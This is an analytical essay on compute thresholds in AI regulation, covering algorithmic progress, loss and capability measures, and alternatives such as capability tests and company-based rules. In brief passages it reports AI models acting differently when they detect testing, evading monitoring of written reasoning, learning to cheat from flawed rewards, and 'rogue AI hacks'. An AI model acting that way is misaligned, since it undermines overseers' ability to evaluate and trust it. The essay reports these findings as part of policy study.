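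Estimates of how much compute a new design saves also depend on the scale of the experiment. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but 75% at 10^25. Researchers who tested it only on small models would conclude that it saved little.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a published training method and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor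 of about 44, or slightly less than a factor of two per year.

That is below even the lowest published estimate of 3, but Patel and Han give good reasons not to apply it to leading models. Many new methods helped mainly by letting developers train much larger models without the training failing or running out of memory, and an experiment with small models can't measure that benefit. Careful data selection may also help small models more, because they have less room to store what they learn. The experiment covered only pretraining and public methods, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and anything companies have kept secret.

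Models have improved at mathematics and general knowledge at such different speeds that a single yearly rate of progress may not mean much. An estimate based on hard mathematics will be much higher than one based on MMLU-Pro.

### Most Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credited algorithms with much of the recent progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining.

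If those frontier models beat the best models of 2025, they would score above 154 on the ECI. That is at least 26 points more than Llama 3.1-405B, with at most two and a half times its compute. Among the Llama 2 models, a tenfold increase in compute added only 19 points. Better methods must therefore account for much of the difference, unless Llama 3.1-405B was unusually weak for its compute.

However, Anthropic published no compute total for any individual model, so nobody outside the company can yet place its models on a chart of capability against compute. The word "most" also allows exceptions. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 FLOP.

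The size of one training run is also a poor guide to the resources behind a model. At $2 per chip-hour, a 10^26 FLOP run on 32,000 H100s would cost about $140 million. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that pays for serving customers, but companies also use a great deal of compute on experiments to find methods that make the final run cheaper.

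Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped to discover scaling laws, thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research, as summarised in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This forecast depends on algorithmic progress remaining fast.

### Loss is not compute

Loss has been proposed as a better measure than compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that companies should compare models by this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's figures and some objections.

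Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code. Its reasoning model o3 had a loss of 0.902, which means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%.

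More compute usually lowers loss, but so do better data and methods. Two models with the same loss may therefore have used very different amounts of compute. OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, and Raschka wanted it plotted against training FLOP instead. Without that version, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute.

Loss doesn't reliably predict capability either. The table combines Kaplan's published figures with Epoch AI's scores for the same models. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different data, so one company's figures can't be compared with the other's.

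| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Epoch AI's own ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's scores show a gap of nearly 10 points, and their confidence intervals don't overlap, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Neither model's training compute is public, and o3's later training may have used a lot, so we can't conclude that o3 took less compute than GPT-4.5.

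Among Anthropic's 2026 models, loss and capability moved together much more closely. From Fable 5 to the company's strongest internal model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 170 to 186. Only one of the seven models with both figures was out of order. But Anthropic was probably also improving the later stages of training over the same months, so lower loss may not explain all of the gain.

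OpenAI's models have improved at different rates on loss and on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI and GPT-5.2 scores 152. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The ECI shows no matching acceleration. Some of the change in loss could be measurement error, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

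### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Reinforcement learning is the most likely reason that o3 beat GPT-4.5. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades its answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to this method. Epoch AI's index also supports this explanation, because its top score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

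An estimate based on pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning. Counting it would help only partly, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one spent on pretraining. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes and learns from 1 trillion tokens of its own answers. At two operations per parameter to write each token and six to learn from it, this takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B. The model's total training compute would hardly change, even if its reasoning improved greatly.

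Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, makes the small model's training compute look too low. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated 1 trillion tokens for a 14-billion-parameter student, generating them would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, while training the student on them would take only about 8 × 10^22. The student's total would leave out both the compute used to generate the tokens and the much larger amount used to train the teacher. Distillation still requires a large training run, but developers can use the resulting model to train many capable small ones.

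Inference compute can improve results without further training. A model with 400 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 500 tokens. If it reasons for 64,000 tokens first, it uses more than 100 times as many, and on a hard problem it may do much better. Test scores therefore depend on how much reasoning the testers allow. In Anthropic's comparison, for example, Claude models ran on the best internal settings and OpenAI's models on the settings available to the public, so small gaps between the two companies' scores are weak evidence of a difference in capability.

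Models also differ in how well they use the extra time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that three researchers at METR, which tests AI models, suggest this could explain why loss and capability have diverged at OpenAI. If newer models had become better at using long answers before 2026, their capability scores would have risen while their loss stayed flat. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an early research note.

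### Predicting a dangerous skill

Governments worry more about particular skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, than about general ability. None of the six benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used measures such a skill directly. However, they found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the differences in models' scores, and that only the strongest factor clearly rose with compute. Compute therefore seems to predict general ability better than it predicts whatever makes a model unusually good at one kind of task.

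The results for mathematics and general knowledge suggest that the compute needed for dangerous skills could fall at different rates. Small models might take longer to acquire a skill that depends on remembering many facts, as some biological work does. Hacking is more like mathematics because a program can check whether an attack worked. This makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning, so the compute it requires could fall quickly.

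A skill can also appear suddenly even when improvement is smooth. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Even with a scaling law that correctly predicted this gradual improvement, a regulator could not tell when the model would become dangerous without also knowing how many steps the task had and how reliably the model had to complete each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development quoted by Mowshowitz, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

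Some safety-relevant abilities seem to improve with pretraining. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models with lower loss could complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Such models are harder to monitor because developers read the written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

A model's behaviour may follow a different pattern from its skills. Anthropic gave four of its models similar later training and measured how often they misbehaved in automated tests. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. If the pattern is real, a larger model could be more capable of harm but less likely to misbehave.

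The December disclosures led backslashN to worry that an amount of compute too small to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have since cut the compute needed to a third. On those guesses, matching Fable 5 would now take about 10^26 FLOP, or some 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. Another threefold improvement would reduce that to about 11,000 H100s.

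## What can a compute threshold be used for?

A compute threshold attaches a legal duty to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's general ability and a worse one to its dangerous skills. A threshold is therefore better suited to choosing which developers must answer a regulator's questions than to deciding which models are safe to release. Existing laws mostly use thresholds this way, although some also require developers to reduce risks.

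### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26, as do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two state laws with a similar one in Illinois because all three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

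| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission can add models below the line, and developers can contest their inclusion |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about planned training, security measures and safety-test results | None for models |
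| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Only companies with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Revenue above $500 million |

Under all four rules, developers count their own compute. In Europe, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. A model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its training data and number of users.

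The state laws focus more on the company. In California, SB 53 applies to a developer once it starts training one model above 10^26 FLOP, and the developer's revenue then determines how much it must publish. Illinois goes furthest, requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

The rules also differ in what they count. The EU AI Act's preamble includes all the computing that improves a model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These differences can determine whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 8 × 10^23 FLOP to have another model write training text. The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold, though pretraining alone falls below it.

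### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the fullest early case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argue that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. They accept that each of these relationships is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but defend using it because the alternatives are harder to use.

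One advantage of compute is that developers can calculate it easily, and can estimate it before training starts because they plan large runs carefully. A regulator can then ask for strong security against model theft during the run. No capability test can give that much notice. Advance estimates work less well for training that follows the planned pretraining run. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models. If so, a model that started at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could cross California's threshold a year later, after several updates, without any single large run.

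Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to avoid this difficulty by counting only pretraining compute. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a regulator would have to keep recounting. The argument was reasonable in 2024, but it is much weaker now that reinforcement learning contributes so much to the best models. The European and Californian definitions are harder to apply but leave out less compute.

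Outsiders can also partly check compute without seeing a developer's code or data, for example through a cloud provider's billing records. Experience since 2024 has shown that the bills give only an upper limit and that some developers train on their own chips. People without such records have made worse estimates. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the company's disclosure in December 2026, Nesov revised this to half as many chips working in a slower number format, or about a quarter of the operations. The revision moved the estimate from well above the American threshold to below it.

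Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. But developers can change their methods. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to stay under a threshold, all previously identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute for inference. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times.

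Using more inference to make up for less training is expensive for a company with a billion users, but not for someone with a narrow aim. A model with 400 billion parameters uses about 5 × 10^16 operations to write 64,000 tokens of reasoning. A million such answers take about 5 × 10^22, or 0.5% of the compute at the European threshold. A hacker looking for software flaws could therefore add a lot of inference at little cost, and no current threshold would count it.

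Finally, the cost of computing rises with the amount used, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, on what they call optimistic assumptions about rental prices. Companies that can spend either amount on computing can probably also afford to meet a reporting requirement.

They conclude from these premises that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter". Models above it would get closer attention, and evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs. Developers could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Regulators already use similar filters elsewhere. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although smaller platforms can also do harm.

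They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They thought improvements after pretraining, which they estimated to be equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times as much training compute, were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. The following January, Caputo (2025) was already warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning from larger pretraining runs to reasoning at the time of use, while lawmakers still relied on the older pattern.

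OpenAI's o1 offers a rough test of the forecast. It had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. If ten times the compute adds 19 points, as in Meta's Llama 2 models, the gain was equivalent to using about 6.5 times the compute, well within the forecast. If 50 times the compute adds only 12 points, as in Llama 3.1, it was equivalent to using more than 150 times the compute. We can't tell from the public data whether the forecast was right or badly wrong.

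### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, took the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so governments are unlikely to reduce risk by setting a fixed compute threshold in law. Scaling laws predict loss, but policymakers care about particular abilities, which researchers have predicted poorly. Small models have repeatedly outperformed larger ones, and techniques such as tool use or step-by-step reasoning can improve a model without adding to its training compute.

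One of Hooker's examples was Falcon-180B, which much smaller models such as Llama 3-8B had overtaken within a year. By the usual formula, training Llama 3-8B took about a fifth as much compute. A slightly later version, Llama 3.1-8B, also scores higher than Falcon-180B on the ECI, though by only four points.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. This is a fair answer to part of the paper, because a threshold doesn't have to measure risk accurately if the law only requires a developer to notify the government and run tests. Many of Hooker's examples also compare an old model with a newer one, which supports revising the threshold more than abandoning it. Hooker in fact suggested thresholds that change with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

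The reply works less well against models from the same year. A first filter can be crude as long as it still catches the most capable models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the American threshold no longer works as a first filter for at least one leading developer. The European threshold, which is ten times lower, may still work.

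### Capable models missed, harmless ones caught

A threshold can cover models that don't need oversight and miss models that do, and the right level depends on how serious each error is. At first, few models were above 10^25 FLOP. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in Europe that had officially passed that level (Inflection-2). Outside estimates added GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, and there may have been a handful more. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25, from 12 developers.

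Some of those models are now unremarkable. Llama 3.1-405B was trained with about four times the compute of the European threshold, but it scores 26 points below the best model of 2025 on the ECI, and anyone has been able to download it since July 2024. Microsoft's Phi-4 scores slightly higher than Llama but was trained with less than a tenth of the threshold compute, so the European rule covers Llama and not Phi-4. Neither model is close to today's frontier, so this error probably does little harm.

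Missing models above the European threshold is more serious. Nesov thinks the Anthropic models below 10^26 FLOP probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, but not necessarily the larger Mythos and Fable. If those two are above 10^26, Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework in California, but it would not have to report on each smaller model. A company with only models below 10^26 FLOP would have neither obligation, however capable its models were.

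Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. But a lower threshold alone might not have been enough, because most of the critical incidents that SB 53 defines involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside the law even if the model were well above the threshold.

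A compute threshold that catches a harmless model creates much less unnecessary work if the developer only has to report it. BIS's 2024 proposal implied about 333 hours of paperwork a year for each company. At that rate, 100 companies reporting needlessly would spend about 33,000 hours a year, or the work of some 18 people. The European duties to evaluate and secure models are more expensive, which is a good reason to let developers contest a model's inclusion.

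The purpose of SB 53 also favours a low threshold. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report on the law's first year, that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better policy later. A report on an unremarkable model adds little to that evidence, but it is also little burden. If a capable model falls below the threshold, the state may learn nothing about it until something goes wrong.

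### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress makes these errors worse each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor every year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = 1 ÷ log10(yearly factor)

The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The factor of two is close to what Patel and Han measured in small public models, and the factors of 3 and 60 are the lowest and highest published estimates. The last column assumes 40% utilisation for 90 days.

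| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^23 | 32 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, for 13 days |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it would mean that in three years one chip could reproduce, in two weeks, a model that now needs tens of thousands of chips. The highest estimates probably reflect unusual cases or short bursts of progress, so they are a poor basis for projecting several years ahead. Even the threefold rate is a problem for lawmakers. If a bill took a year to pass and another year to come into force, its threshold would by then be about nine times too high for the capability lawmakers had in mind.

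Falling compute prices add to the effect. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $17 million after one year and $4 million after two. To still cover that capability, a threshold would by then have to apply to much smaller organisations.

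Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold, for instance if models above it prove harmless or if too many small developers come under it. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what the rule is for. The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that rises with the largest training runs. A government that wanted to know about every model able to help make a biological weapon would need a threshold that falls.

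These two aims soon require different thresholds. Suppose the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, as it did from 2010 to 2024, while the compute needed for a known dangerous capability falls threefold a year. If both start at 10^26 FLOP, after two years the largest run takes 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the dangerous capability needs only 1.1 × 10^25. With a 144-fold gap, a single threshold could track the newest models or the known danger, but not both. One way the European Commission can get around this is by using its power to designate models below the threshold, provided it finds out about them.

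### Lowering or revising the number

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish says the change could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Nobody can check that comparison while other developers keep their training compute secret. The added burden would probably be modest in any case, since companies that sell their models in Europe already have to determine whether their training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP.

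Combining the lower threshold with the existing revenue test would spare most small developers. However, lowering the threshold would offset only two years of progress if progress ran at threefold a year, or seven months at sixtyfold. The change is worth making because it is easy, but it doesn't remove the need for further changes.

Regular revision would help more. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and the US order required the Commerce Department to update the US threshold. California reviews its definition annually but needs legislation to change it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold revised yearly would be at most about three times too high, but if it falls tenfold, the threshold could be ten times too high just before each revision. A regulator would also need current data on how much compute capable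 models took, which developers usually keep secret. Requiring them to report it confidentially would be more useful than further debate about the right number.

### Testing what models can do

Capability tests address the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. A test would treat Phi-4 and Llama 3.1-405B as similar despite the 50-fold difference in compute, and it would include the effects of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wants companies to track a broad capability score after training, whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research humans still oversee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation.

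Heim and Koessler object that a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, or test every model that does, so someone has to choose which ones are worth the expense. Tests also go out of date, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Capability tests therefore complement a threshold better than they replace it. They are the obvious basis for decisions about safeguards or release, which compute can't support.

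A law could use a short, cheap test to catch efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. For example, it could require any developer that spends more than a few million dollars on computing to run a standard set of benchmarks, and then require fuller tests of the models that score high. This would have flagged Phi-4. Developers would have an incentive to make their models look weak, so an independent tester would need to repeat some of the tests.

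### Limiting loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits would determine when to stop, while most thresholds in law only determine who must report. But loss could serve as a legal trigger too. Its clear advantage over compute is that it will usually reflect the improvement when better methods let a developer build a stronger base model with fewer operations. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus of METR, who thinks loss is a much better guide than compute for this reason.

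Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. First, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Second, a developer could easily raise the loss without harming the finished product, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding other training objectives. Third, a higher loss would cost the company almost nothing, because customers pay for what the product can do.

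Kaplan's third concern is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one rewards a model can teach the model to cheat. In the company's preliminary data, its larger models also misbehave less. The concern is plausible, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that don't restrict its next pretraining run.

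Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who do not share that interest, reach a similar view in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think a limit on loss would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. They too say the measure can be gamed, since a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

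Loss is also harder for a regulator to measure than compute. A cloud provider can estimate a customer's compute from the customer's bills, but only someone with access to the model can measure its loss. An inspector would need to run every company's model on a secret set of test text that no developer had trained on. This is possible with the resident evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted, but a loss threshold would lack much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

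### Duties based on the company

A rule can instead apply to companies above a certain size, regardless of how much compute their individual models took. California and New York already do this in part with their revenue thresholds. If SB 53 dropped its compute test and applied to every AI developer with revenue above $500 million, Anthropic's efficiency would not affect whether the law covered it.

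Revenue is easy to audit, but a revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory with no products and could cover a large retailer that trains a small model for its own website. Spending on AI development would be a better test because it would cover the laboratory and leave out most retailers. A company that found more efficient methods would still be covered unless it also chose to spend less. But accountants would have to separate development costs from the cost of serving customers, which gets harder when the same chips do both.

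Neither a compute threshold nor company-based rules would catch a small group that copied a capable model or trained one cheaply after the methods had spread. Company-based rules suit risks that arise inside the leading developers, such as poor security or the use of powerful models before release, while a compute threshold can in principle apply to anyone. It makes sense to use both and let either one trigger the basic reporting duties.

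### Rules on inference

Ansari points out that the training thresholds in Europe, the United States and Britain don't address inference. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after release. Fifteen of them rely on technology that large commercial providers already use. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

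The ratings also assume that the provider cooperates and the user isn't very capable. No method in the taxonomy is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who can fine-tune a downloadable model can remove its safeguards, and rules on commercial providers don't cover models run on personal computers. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training. A large training run involves one identifiable customer and a long contract, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Monitoring these requests would intrude much more on users' privacy than counting chip-hours does.

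Inference rules are therefore most useful for the few largest providers and the most dangerous uses. A total limit on inference would make little sense, because most of it is harmless work for ordinary customers. A provider could more reasonably watch for a customer using an unusual amount of compute for a dangerous purpose, such as finding flaws in other people's software.

### Total computing power

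Chip tracking can still be useful even if, as Kaplan claims, a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and much of this compute is not counted in the total for a finished model.

In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of the research and development spending paid for experiments and other research instead of the final training runs of released models. At Anthropic, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1.4% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although much of the rest went to serving customers.

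Regulators may get better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. Outside evaluators working inside the company would verify the figures. A regulator would learn much more from the breakdown of compute than from the total, because a million chips serving customers affect the pace of progress very differently from a million chips running experiments.

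Total computing power also remains a more useful measure than a training threshold as methods improve. A company that learns to train a model with a third of the compute rarely gives up the other two-thirds, because it can use them to run more experiments or train a larger model. Some new methods also save much more at large scale, as in Davidson's hypothetical example, so the companies with the most chips may gain the most from them. As AI agents do more of the research, they will use more compute for inference, which training thresholds don't count but a record of total use would include.

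A law could attach duties to this total, for example by applying to any company that used more than 10^27 operations in a year for AI development. That is about 80,000 H100s working all year at 40% utilisation, a low enough threshold to cover every leading developer. The rule would have to count rented chips as well as owned ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic own so few. It would also have to define development, or it would cover companies that use their chips only to run finished models.

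A threshold on total compute identifies the companies that can advance AI. A government needs to know who they are if it wants to oversee frontier development or negotiate a slower pace. The threshold is much less useful for finding someone who cheaply reproduces an old result with a few thousand chips.
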